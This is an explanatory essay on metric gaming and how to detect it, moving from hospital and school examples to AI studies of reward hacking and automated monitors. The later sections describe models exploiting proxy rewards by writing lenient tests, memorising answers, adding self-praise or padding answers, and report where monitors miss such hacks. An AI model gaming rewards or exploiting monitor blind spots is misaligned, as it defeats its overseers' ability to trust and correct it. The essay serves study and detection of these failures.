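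Gaming at a target's threshold doesn't rule out real improvement elsewhere. A hospital might have shortened most waits honestly and then falsified the last few. Hamblin and Shuker say this kind of gaming adds to an initial, genuine improvement, and they cite research associating New Zealand's target with lower mortality.

Exam results offer stronger evidence of manipulation, because pupils and teachers can't control a score as precisely as hospital staff can time their actions. Extra lessons for pupils likely to fail will raise their marks, but some will gain three points and others ten. A sharp break in the distribution of scores at the pass mark therefore suggests that somebody changed the scores after seeing them.

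The economist Thomas Dee and colleagues studied a break in the distribution of scores on New York's Regents exams, which pupils must pass to graduate from high school. Teachers marked their own school's papers, and in some subjects the rules required them to re-mark papers that had just failed. Scores clustered at the pass marks and were scarce immediately below them. Dee and colleagues estimated that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores that would otherwise have been just below a pass mark.

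Changes to the marking system helped confirm this explanation. The state stopped schools from re-marking papers that had narrowly failed, and New York City later had teachers from other schools do the marking. The bunching then disappeared. If it had come from the design of the exam, or from pupils working just hard enough to pass, it should have continued after the markers changed.

The inflation had mixed effects on pupils. Dee and colleagues found that having a score inflated made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate but about 10 points less likely to take advanced courses. They suggest that it helped weaker pupils who might have dropped out and hurt stronger ones who would have learned more by retaking the subject. Whether the manipulation damaged the metric's purpose depends on whether the exam exists to get pupils through school or to certify what they know.

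The bunching test assumes that honest results run smoothly across the threshold, but this can be false. A score conversion table may make some marks impossible and others common, and a hospital may discharge many patients at once because a shift ends. Comparing the data with a period or place where the threshold doesn't apply helps, since a lump with an innocent cause should appear there too.

The test also detects only manipulation near a cutoff. If the sales firm pays a bonus to anyone who scores above 80, staff who give away just enough to reach 81 will create a visible lump in the distribution there. If the firm instead pays a little more for every extra point, staff have no reason to stop at any particular score, so the giveaways leave no lump.

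### Improbable patterns

Some manipulation leaves traces in the detailed records behind a score, such as times of day. If staff record times to the minute, about a tenth should end in each digit, so a large surplus ending in 0 or 5 shows that people are rounding. Rounding may be harmless, but a department that rounds 6:02 down to 6:00 and never rounds 5:58 up is deliberately rounding in one direction. Hamblin and Shuker list this "opportunistic rounding" among the signs of manipulation in emergency department data.

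The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt developed a much more elaborate method to find teachers in Chicago who had cheated on their pupils' multiple-choice tests. It combined two kinds of evidence about each class:

- *Unexpected changes in scores*: the class made an unusually large gain one year, and its pupils lost ground or gained little the next. Real learning should mostly last, whereas pupils can't take altered answers with them to another teacher.
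- *Suspicious answers*: many pupils gave the same answers to a run of consecutive questions, or got hard questions right while missing easy ones. A teacher with little time to alter answer sheets may well fill in the same block of questions for several pupils.

A shared block is suspicious because it is very unlikely to arise if pupils work independently. If each pupil has an even chance of answering each of six consecutive questions correctly, the chance that one pupil gets all six right is 1 in 64, and the chance that exactly 12 of 25 pupils do so is around one in a quadrillion. But pupils in one class share a teacher, so their answers aren't independent. If she had just taught the topic that those six questions cover, half the class might well get them right honestly.

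Requiring both large gains that fade and unusual patterns of mistakes reduces false alarms. An excellent teacher may produce large gains, but they should last, and her pupils should make ordinary mistakes. If 5% of honest classes looked suspicious on each count, and the two were unrelated, one honest class in 400 would look suspicious on both. In a district with 4,000 honest classes, ten innocent teachers would still come under suspicion, and more would if good teaching sometimes produced both patterns.

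Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary school classes each year. The figure is a minimum because a careful cheater could avoid detection by changing different answers for each pupil. They also found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

The method was checked in 2002, when the Chicago school district retested more than 100 classes shortly after the original exam, without letting teachers handle the answer sheets. The method had flagged some of these classes, others had made large gains without suspicious answers, and the rest were chosen at random for comparison. Scores fell sharply in the flagged classes but held steady in the other two groups.

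The retest is unusually good evidence that a detector works, because Jacob and Levitt had classified the classes before anyone saw the new results and because it independently measured what pupils knew. The classes with honest gains matter most, since a method that flagged every large improvement would have led to false accusations against their teachers. The district couldn't have afforded to retest every class under such conditions, but it could use the method to choose which classes to retest.

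In *Performance indicators* (Bird, Cox and colleagues, 2005), the Royal Statistical Society's working party on public services recommends similar restraint with performance figures in general. It advises treating them as "screening devices" because they are usually tentative. A suspicious pattern calls for even more caution, because someone may lose their job over it.

### Gradual drift

A metric can lose its link to its goal without producing any of these patterns. Suppose the sales firm's staff all become slightly more generous with discounts each month. Over three years, the average satisfaction score climbs from 60 to 75, while the differences between staff stay the same. The scores are far below any ceiling, there is no threshold for them to bunch around, and each form records the answer the client gave, so better service could have produced the same data.

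Coaching for exams can be just as hard to detect. Pupils who have memorised the usual Pythagoras ratios answer the questions themselves, so their answer sheets contain nothing improbable. If schools across a state adopt the same preparation books over several years, scores rise steadily everywhere.

Van Thiel and Leeuw describe a case from the British National Health Service, which promised that no patient would wait more than two years for an operation. Average recorded waits fell because hospitals postponed patients' first consultations, and waits were recorded only from that point. Patients still waited as long as before, but no analysis of the recorded waits could have shown this because the data excluded the time before the consultation.

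Drift can also make good work look bad. Bird and colleagues warn that an indicator becomes ambiguous when the mix of cases changes over time, and van Thiel and Leeuw give an example from the Dutch police. The percentage of crimes solved was falling, which suggested worse performance, but the police were arresting more offenders than before and the courts were punishing more of them. Crime had become more violent, yet the metric counted minor and serious offences equally. The police were also catching more people in groups, and ten arrests for one broken window counted as only one solved crime. The researchers who studied the case concluded that the problem was the indicator, not the police's performance, but they needed figures on arrests and prosecutions to establish this.

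## Checking a metric against the reasons written down for it

The share of crimes solved was a fair measure of Dutch police work only while the mix of crimes stayed roughly the same. If the police had written that condition down when they adopted the metric, someone could have checked it every year. An organisation using this method writes down the claims that link the metric to the goal, and the conditions each claim depends on. For each condition, it states what data to check and what result would count as a failure. When a check fails, the organisation reviews the metric, even if the scores look good.

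At the sales firm, a monthly check on whether staff still charged the normal price would have exposed the giveaways early, without a control group or a measure of each person's contribution. But this kind of check is possible only if someone has already thought of the condition to test.

### Starting from the goal

*The Goal Question Metric Approach* (Basili, Caldiera and Rombach, 1994) describes a well-known scheme from software engineering in which an organisation states a goal, turns it into questions, and then picks metrics to answer them. The goal must include a purpose, an issue, an object to measure and a viewpoint. Engineers first used the approach to study defects in software projects at NASA.

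In their main example, the goal is to handle requests to change a team's software more quickly, from the project manager's viewpoint. One question is how fast the team works now, which is measured by the average time per request, the standard deviation and the share of requests that take longer than a set limit. Another is whether the team follows its documented process, which the manager's own rating and the exceptions found in reviews help to answer.

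The question about the documented process checks whether the team is still doing the whole job. Suppose the average time falls from ten days to six, but reviews find that many more changes have skipped testing. The team is then faster partly because it is doing less of the work. Basili and colleagues recommend choosing measures that also help to evaluate "the reliability of the model" behind them. Later extensions of the scheme explicitly record assumptions, for example that better customer satisfaction will increase sales.

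### One health indicator as a chain of claims

NICE, the British health institute whose advisers proposed the retirement statistics for general practice, has a similar list of questions for new indicators. Its *Criteria to appraise the validity of indicators* has six headings: importance, evidence base, specification, feasibility, acceptability and risk. An advisory committee uses the criteria to decide whether an indicator in development should go forward.

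The table illustrates how some of these criteria apply to the diabetes indicator for blood pressure control. It does not show NICE's own reasoning.

| Claim | Condition | Possible check | Related NICE criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded readings are accurate | Staff write down what the monitor shows | Have an outside nurse measure a sample of patients again | The indicator measures what it is designed to measure |
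| The rate describes the practice's diabetic patients | The practice leaves few of them out | Track the exception rate | The indicator has defined exclusions |
| Better care by the practice lowers blood pressure | Patients can get the treatment and take it | Compare practices with similar patients | Performance is within the practice's control |
| Lower blood pressure prevents strokes and heart attacks | This holds for the drugs and levels now in use | Read new trials and guidelines every year | The indicator aligns with the evidence base |
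| The benefits outweigh the harms | Doctors don't overtreat frail patients | Track falls and fainting among treated patients | The risk of unintended consequences is acceptable |

A failed check shows which part of the reasoning has gone wrong, and so what to do about it. If the outside nurse finds much higher readings than the practice recorded, officials need to investigate the practice. If a new trial shows that patients over 80 do better with a higher target, the practice has done nothing wrong and officials need to change the indicator.

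The method can also detect that a metric has lost its link to its purpose when the scores don't show it. For example, an annual comparison with the guidelines would have caught the outdated lithium indicator, which the five retirement statistics could not detect.

The checks have to continue after the metric is in use. For example, one of NICE's criteria is that practices are known to vary, which will eventually stop being true if the indicator succeeds. But continuing every check is expensive. Five checks on each of the British scheme's 134 indicators would have meant 670 checks, some as costly as sending out a nurse, so officials would have to run the cheap ones often and the expensive ones on a sample.

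### What reviewers find when they look for the reasons

Psychologists have long faced this problem when testing for things they can't observe directly, such as personality. They use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. AI researchers face the same problem with *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. A benchmark's developers might use school mathematics problems to support claims about "reasoning".

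In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well developers justify such claims. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, used a language model to screen out irrelevant ones, and had 29 experts review the remaining 445 benchmarks. Of these, 78.2% had a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two benchmarks in five had a widely agreed definition. Just over half of the benchmarks (53.4%) had any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

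These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Users of a benchmark with no stated rationale can't tell which conditions to watch, or notice when one stops holding, though the benchmark may still be good. Bean and colleagues therefore ask developers to justify the whole "chain of decisions", from the definition through the choice of tasks and individual questions to the final claims. For example, a developer who borrows questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators will get numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A model's score on them won't predict how it handles larger numbers.

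Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school mathematics problems. Its developers defined what it covers, wrote new questions, and gave their model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would matter less. They didn't analyse the models' errors or keep any questions secret. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for school mathematics, but that claims about "logical reasoning" need more justification.

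The strongest evidence against recent GSM8K scores came from testing models on new questions of the same kind. The models did significantly worse on these, probably because they had met the original questions in training. A review of the written reasons could show that GSM8K had no protection against this, but not that it had happened. Audits of individual benchmarks supply this kind of evidence. Researchers can also test whether a benchmark's scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability and differ from those of tests of other abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts that approach to 56 benchmarks.

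### Using AI to search the documents

In a large organisation, finding the requirements to review can be the hardest part. San Francisco's municipal code and its board's resolutions contain about 16 million words, and over the decades they have required city departments to write hundreds of regular reports. A reporting duty can outlive its purpose just as a metric can.

Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) built an AI system called STARA to find these duties. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) explains that STARA splits the code into separate provisions and attaches the headings, definitions and cross-references needed to understand each one. Language models then classify the provisions and extract the details. According to Apolitical, a website for public servants, the team began by clearly defining a mandated report.

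The search found 528 required reports, more than twice as many as in 2000. The City Attorney's Office then asked city departments which ones were obsolete, could be simpler or no longer served a purpose. It proposed to delete or merge 36% of the requirements that were open to amendment, or 174 reports according to the Daily Journal. One required a report on newspaper racks every two years. Another, 80 years old, required quarterly reports from the Redevelopment Agency, which the city had since restructured and which already reported the same things elsewhere.

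Surani and colleagues give some evidence that the system is accurate. In a similar search for the city's commissions, it found all 111 that officials already knew about and 33 more. This suggests that it misses few commissions, at least among those already on record. They also report that it made leading language models up to three times as accurate on complex legal searches as a general-purpose AI system. Neither result measures how well anyone can judge whether a report is still useful, which was the job of city staff.

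That judgement was harder than the search. Departments have an interest in writing fewer reports, and the people who rely on a report may work elsewhere. Mission Local (2026) reports that the city's supervisors postponed their vote after several of them, and the board's clerk, said they couldn't make sense of all the changes. One supervisor used an AI model to understand the ordinance. It passed by 7 votes to 4 in July 2026, after amendments restored reporting requirements on domestic violence, sexual harassment and help for small businesses. These were probably false alarms, because people still wanted to read the reports. Some supervisors also objected to auditing the city's surveillance technology every five years instead of every year, and one of them said the reporting requirements existed "for a reason".

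### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The method's main weakness is that people can attach checks only to conditions they have thought of. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, measured how much this matters in an experiment with AI agents. The agents wrote programs to perform tasks such as playing an arcade game, then improved them over repeated trials. The finished programs ran without the agents.

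Some program formats required the agent to declare what each rule relied on and to attach a check to each of these assumptions. At every step, a check could confirm its assumption, contradict it or do neither. The program raised an alarm if a check produced at least three contradictions and more contradictions than confirmations. Cao and colleagues then changed the environment and recorded which failures set off an alarm, counting a program as failing if its performance fell below half its original level.

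In the game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and rescues divers. One program declared that touching a diver would add one to the number on board, and it checked this whenever a touch occurred. Cao and colleagues then made the divers swim away whenever the submarine came near. The submarine never touched one again, so the check had nothing to test. Steering and oxygen worked as before, so the program's other checks passed. Rescues fell from 3.6 per game to none, but the program raised no alarm in any of ten games. The change had broken the link between chasing a diver and catching it, which the program had neither declared nor checked.

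A general monitor with no list of assumptions raised an alarm in all ten games. It had learned the normal range of many simple statistics from 20 earlier games, and it detected that the number of divers on board had stopped changing at the usual rate.

The sales firm could make the same mistake. Suppose it checks that returning clients pay the list price. If clients stop returning, no sale can break the rule, so the check passes every month.

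The table gives the wider results for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The outcome rule raises an alarm when a program's success count falls below half its normal average. The last column shows how often the general monitor raised an alarm when the environment had changed but the program still worked.

| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the outcome rule | Missed by the general monitor | Monitor's unnecessary alarms |
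|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (game) | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo (game) | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% | 58% |
| Adjusting the capacity of an online service | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld (daily reports from app data) | 28 | 89% | Not available | 61% | 40% |
| Craftax (game) | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

In three of the tasks, the general monitor detected most failures but also reacted to most harmless changes. In Craftax it was useless, because it raised an alarm on 68% of days when nothing had changed. The outcome rule did much better, but it had the advantage of measuring nearly the same thing that Cao and colleagues used to define failure. An organisation that can observe its goal so directly has less need for a written rationale. AppWorld is closer to the usual problem with metrics, because the program there can't observe whether its report is correct.

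The exact percentages are uncertain because the study used few programs and few kinds of change. Given that uncertainty, it is clear only in AppWorld that the declared checks miss more than half of failures.

Declaring the right condition doesn't guarantee a useful check either. Two AI models, which weren't told which failures had raised an alarm, judged whether the agents had declared the relation that broke. One judged that they had in 40% of cases and the other in 51%.

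Recording how often each check applies helps detect more failures. In Seaquest, an alarm based on unusual numbers of contradictions missed 61% of failures. When Cao and colleagues also tracked unusual numbers of confirmations, it missed 15%, and false alarms stayed at about 4%. They chose the alarm's settings on the same data, but with those settings unchanged, it missed between 11% and 20% of failures in other sets of Codex programs. An organisation should therefore treat a check with no cases to examine as a warning rather than a pass.

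Codex also wrote much better checks when its instructions explained that only an alarm would call it back to repair the program. The share of failures that its new programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Every new Seaquest program checked that rescues continued within a time limit. Without the time limits, the programs would have missed 70% of failures, so the improvement came from checking the goal itself, not from better checks on individual conditions. The AppWorld programs could not check the goal itself, so they requested the same information in different ways and compared the answers.

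Three open models still missed 84% to 100% of AppWorld failures after the same explanation. Asking for more checks didn't work either. When Cao and colleagues told Codex to monitor every kind of object and the range of every number in Seaquest, its monitors caught every failure but also raised an alarm in 99.8% of unchanged games.

### Whether the metric is the right thing to test

Checking a metric against its goal assumes that the goal is clear enough for the comparison. In *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies* (2024), the psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols argues that it usually isn't. He describes most proxies as "impossible translations" of abstract goals with many meanings into a single concrete measure. In his view, whether a proxy counts as a success depends on society's willingness to maintain the illusion that it has achieved the goal.

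The objection has some force for goals such as "harmlessness" in AI systems, which Bean and colleagues give as an example of a contested definition. It has much less force for the arrhythmia drugs, because survival has only one meaning. An organisation can still partly test whether it is meeting a contested goal if it writes down which meaning it has chosen and what that meaning leaves out. A school system can find out whether its pupils are better at using Pythagoras' theorem without settling what education is for. But people who choose different meanings may reach opposite conclusions about the same metric, and checking the metric cannot settle which meaning is right.

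The writer Dan Davies thinks doubts about a metric often point to a problem with how the work is organised. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, he cites a backgammon proverb that a player who can't decide between two moves should look for a third. Davies argues that gaming affects indirect measures, and that managers need those mostly because they supervise the details of other people's work. He would have them agree on the output they want and the resources available, then let the team decide how to produce it. The sales firm could give each branch a budget and a profit target and stop scoring client satisfaction.

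This would remove the reason to give products away, but measures of output can mislead too. A branch could raise this year's profit by neglecting clients who would have come back next year. One reader of the essay replied to Davies' smallpox example that officials can count only the cases they detect, so they can lower the count by testing less.

Davies accepts that very few managers can hand the work to a completely trustworthy team. He recommends that the rest use several overlapping measures, replace them regularly, and use them to decide where to investigate instead of attaching large rewards or penalties to them.

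## Automated detectors tested on AI training runs and transcripts

When the sales firm's satisfaction scores stop tracking profit, the firm may never learn when the giveaways began or who started them. Without that information, it is hard to judge whether a detection method works. The Chicago retest of suspicious school classes was a rare exception because it gave researchers an independent check. AI researchers can create such a check by training a model to raise one score, recording a second score not used in training, and grading a detector against the second.

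In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the best-known early measurements of how a proxy score diverges from the true score during optimisation. Collecting human judgements throughout training would have been slow and expensive, so they used one fixed reward model in place of people and trained other reward models to imitate it. They then trained a language model to score highly on an imitation. As the language model moved further from its original behaviour, the imitation's score kept rising. The fixed model's score, which they treated as the true score, rose at first, peaked and then fell. The peak could not be detected from the imitation's score alone.

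Gao and colleagues studied the shape of the curve and did not test whether anyone could spot the peak. Later researchers changed the design to test detectors. Some plant a known flaw in the score, so they know what the model will exploit and roughly when it starts. Others use tasks with an answer key, so the true score doesn't depend on another model's rating. These later researchers have also found cases where the true score has no early rise.

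### Comparing the two scores during training

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy reward rose when the model cited more cases, used more legal jargon or wrote longer answers, regardless of whether the answers were correct. On 320 held-out questions, the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%.

The model's instructions required it to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". It did so 90% of the time before training and 10.9% afterwards. The software cut off every output at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the proxy would have rewarded even longer outputs, so the model wrote up to the limit. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid giving an answer or was cut off before it reached one.

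Two proposed detectors compare the proxy reward, p, with a true reward, r, which is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer.

- The *rolling correlation* is corr(p, r) over the most recent outputs, in this case 128 of them. A value near 1 is supposed to be healthy.
- The *regret gap* at time t is [p(t) − p(0)] − α[r(t) − r(0)], where p and r are smoothed averages. The constant α is Cov(p, r) / Var(r), calculated over the first 10% of training.

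α converts true reward into units of proxy reward. Suppose that early in training the proxy rises by 2 points for each point of true reward, so that α is 2. If the proxy later stands 3 points above its starting level and the true reward 0.5 points above, the true gain accounts for 1 of the 3 points and the regret gap is 2.

In the legal experiment, the rolling correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.020. With 128 outputs, chance alone moves a correlation by about 0.09 in either direction, so this is indistinguishable from zero. The result correctly shows that the proxy was unrelated to correctness. It doesn't show a break, because there was no earlier period when the proxy was valid, in the sense used for the sales firm. A correlation can fall during training because the values vary less (range restriction), and most outputs in this experiment ended up at nearly the same length.

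The regret gap ended at 1.097, which Sahoo and Shenk interpret as about 1.1 points of proxy reward without a matching gain in true reward. The calculation assumes that the two rewards move together during the first 10% of training, and here they probably didn't. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy rose. If the training outputs followed the same pattern, α would be negative. The formula would then treat a falling true reward as normal when the proxy rises, and further declines in true reward would shrink the gap.

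The published figures give some support to this worry. The smoothed proxy rose by about 2.2 points while the true reward stayed roughly flat, so the gap should have ended near 2.2, but it ended at about half that. The gap was noisy and at times came close to 2, so the final reading may be partly chance.

The true reward was also a poor measure for detecting this failure, because a model that guesses at random and a model that never answers both average about zero. The average true reward on the 320 questions works out at 0.10 before training and 0.035 after it, a small change given that accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. A count of correct answers would have shown the drop clearly.

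Both detectors need true rewards throughout training. Sahoo and Shenk had them because the legal questions in their collection come with answers, but a developer with such answers could simply plot the true reward. The detectors would be more useful to someone who can check only a few outputs, but they would then react slowly. If experts graded one output in every hundred, the entire run of about 15,000 outputs would yield about 150 grades, little more than one window of 128.

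Sahoo and Shenk also tried a detector that doesn't need the true reward. It scores each output from 0 to 1 on how lawyerly it looks, but the score depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded. The average score rose from 0.84 before training to 0.98 afterwards. By then nearly every output was close to the maximum, so the detector could no longer separate good outputs from bad ones. They conclude that a detector has to be structurally independent of the metric it monitors.

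### Finding when the hacking began

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested detectors that don't use the true score. They trained a small model to follow instructions or answer health questions, and a larger model, the *judge*, scored its outputs against a written list of criteria. For training, they gave the judge an artificial weakness by adding 0.5 to its ordinary score whenever an output had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a set format, a polite closing phrase or praise for itself.

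In six of eight training runs, the model found the bonus and began to pursue it. On a separate test of instruction following, the model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7, compared with 31.7 before any training and 33.3 after training without a bonus. The model rewarded for a polite tone in health answers scored 43.2 on a separate health test, slightly above the untrained model's 42.8 but well below the 47.4 that ordinary training achieved. Whether the polite-tone bonus did harm depends on the baseline, as in Neth's example of happiness and beauty.

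Hacking spreads gradually, so when it starts depends partly on how the start is defined. Wang and colleagues looked for the first training step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring outputs containing the rewarded feature had passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, used the most common step as the reference start, and kept the earliest and latest steps as a range. The range was 4 steps wide in one run and 142 in another.

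They gave several detectors the training logs with the bonus and the judge's ordinary score left out. One was a fixed monitor, a language model that read three outputs from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. Another was an agent built for the task, which could choose what to read and could write programs to analyse it. They also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. The table shows the step at which each detector placed the start of hacking.

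| Task and rewarded feature | Reference (range) | Specialised agent | Claude Code with Opus | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Instructions, set format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Health, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | Missed |
| Health, polite tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | Missed |
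| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | Missed |

The specialised agent was off by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the run with the widest range. The fixed monitor missed all three health runs. A second version that also received the training score missed the same three, and its dates for the other runs had a larger total error.

The fixed monitor and the specialised agent in the table used the same language model, so the difference comes from how they worked. A health answer that invites the patient to "feel free" to ask more is suspicious only if most answers end that way and few did earlier in training. The agent compared early and late outputs, guessed what the shortcut was, counted how often it occurred at steps in between, and narrowed down when it began to rise sharply. This cost about five cents per run, compared with a third of a cent for the fixed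 monitor.

The agent was also much more consistent than the fixed monitor. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test on four of the runs, the agent's timing estimates typically varied by about 8 steps, and the monitor's by more than 160.

An agent can correctly identify when a problem began but misidentify the problem. In the health run that rewarded certain words, the agent reported that the model was making its answers longer, although it cited the "feel free" pattern as evidence. A developer who acted on that diagnosis might limit the length of answers and leave the real fault in place.

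All six scored runs contained hacking, so these results don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a run without hacking. A natural first test would be to try the agent on the two runs in which the model never found the bonus. Two runs are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but an alarm on either would be informative.

### Predicting the onset before training

Hacking began anywhere between step 68 and step 478 in these runs, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the timing depended on whether ordinary training discouraged the behaviour that earned the bonus. During the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were only about half as high in successful outputs as in unsuccessful ones, so ordinary training discouraged it, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit the bonus for it. Polite tone and certain words were about equally common in both kinds of output, and the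 model exploited them by step 116 at the latest. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that when hacking begins can sometimes be predicted.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) attempt such predictions in *SimHack*. They recorded 325 training runs in which models solved programming problems and could cheat, in one version by writing their own lenient tests and passing those, and in the other by memorising the example answers shown in the problem. The runs cover 33 *recipes*, which differ in features such as the starting model, the order of the problems, the size of each update and the number of attempts per problem. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the outputs are hacks.

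Deng and colleagues found that a model's initial rate of hacking doesn't reliably predict how soon it will reach this point. Some models with a higher initial rate took much longer. The training recipe also affects the timing, and repeated runs of the same recipe can differ because the outputs are partly random.

Their simulator ignores the model's billions of internal parameters. For each problem, it keeps only three probabilities: that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. It then repeats two operations:

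1. It draws a batch of imaginary attempts, B, from the current probabilities, S.
2. It updates the probabilities by a rule of the form S(next) ∝ α(B) × S + β(B).

The α term strengthens or weakens tendencies that already exist, and the β term adds new ones. Both depend on the whole batch, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on another. Deng and colleagues estimate these effects from real training runs, then simulate a new recipe 100 times to obtain a distribution of onset dates. (They actually apply the rule to log-odds, which keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1.)

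In the main test, the simulator was fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used to predict the median onset for eight recipes on a model with 4 billion. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others gave an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. The simulator can be more accurate than real runs because the median of only five runs varies a lot by chance.

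Both methods had exactly zero error on one of the eight recipes, most likely because hacking never took over before training ended and every run received the same maximum value. Excluding that recipe raises the simulator's average error to 12.9%. The largest error for any recipe was 19.3%.

The ten small runs took about 133 hours of processor time, and a single run of the larger model took about 49, so the method saves processor time once a developer wants to compare more than a few recipes. Deng and colleagues used it to choose four orders in which to present the problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orders. Some of this difference may be due to the people who designed the orders, since they were already trying to delay hacking. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives.

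The simulator needs example runs from the same set of problems, with every hack labelled. Deng and colleagues could label theirs with rules because they knew both loopholes. A simulator fitted to those labels can predict when a known hack will take over, but it has no category for a hack that the rules don't cover.

### Asking a language model to read the transcript

A training run produces thousands of outputs, and a developer often needs to know which of them got their scores by doing the task as intended. One approach is to have a language model judge this from the full transcript of a task, including the instructions, the response and any tool use. For example, if a model is asked for a program that groups similar documents and writes one that only lists the groups the test expects, the judge should notice that the program wouldn't work on other documents.

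*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public collections into one benchmark for detecting reward hacking. Its main test uses 5,021 transcripts from six of the collections, and about half of them contain reward hacking. For each transcript, an automated judge explains its reasoning and gives a probability from 0 to 100 that the transcript contains reward hacking. A score of 50 or more counts as an alarm. The judge isn't given the transcript's source or label.

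The usual summary of such scores is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen transcript containing a hack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures how well a judge ranks transcripts. It doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so it can't show how many false alarms the judge will raise.

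| Judge | AUROC, all transcripts pooled | False-alarm rate | Accuracy on tool-use sources | Accuracy on other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

A sixth judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, also reached 0.960, but its provider withdrew it before it was tested on one of the tool-use sources. Quan and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models could serve as cheap monitors, so these figures aren't an upper limit for the most capable models.

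Even the lowest false-alarm rate is a problem when hacks are rare. Gemini's accuracy and false-alarm rate imply that it detected about 89% of the hacks. If 100 of a developer's 10,000 transcripts were hacks, Gemini would flag about 89 hacks and 218 clean transcripts at the same rates, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be right. GPT-5 Nano would flag about 85 hacks and 3,500 clean transcripts. People could read all of the roughly 307 transcripts Gemini flagged, so it would be useful for screening, which is how the Royal Statistical Society recommends using performance figures.

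A judge's test results also depend on how its input is prepared. When Quan and colleagues removed the written reasoning from the transcripts, the AUROC of a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, rose from 0.779 to 0.849. On a different set of transcripts, the same change lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950. They also had one model pick out suspicious passages for another to judge. Qwen 3.5 Flash reached 0.958 with passages it had picked itself, but only 0.879 with passages picked by GPT-5 Nano.

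### What a pooled score can hide

Two of the six sources, MALT and TRACE, consist of transcripts in which an AI agent uses tools over many steps, for example to edit files and run programs. The four strongest judges that read all six sources were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the other four, mostly because they missed more hacks. The share of hacks they detected was 25 to 28 percentage points lower.

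The pooled figures barely show this, because only about 19% of the transcripts came from those two sources. Qwen 3.5 Flash's overall accuracy of 93.1% is a weighted average of 80.2% on those two sources and 96.1% on the rest. A company monitoring coding agents should expect accuracy closer to 80%. Accuracy on long tasks may be lower still, because Quan and colleagues excluded transcripts over 32,000 tokens. All 153 of those came from MALT and made up more than a quarter of it.

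Tool use may not be the cause of the difference, because the two sources also differ from the others in length, in the kinds of hack they contain and in how people checked the labels. GPT-5 Nano was 9.4 points *more* accurate on those two sources, mainly because it did badly on the others.

Pooling can also create an appearance of skill where there is none. Here is an invented example in which a judge gives every transcript from source A a score of about 80 and every transcript from source B about 20, whatever they contain:

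| Source | Hacks | Clean transcripts | AUROC within the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 0.5 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 0.5 |
| Both pooled | 100 | 100 | 0.9 |

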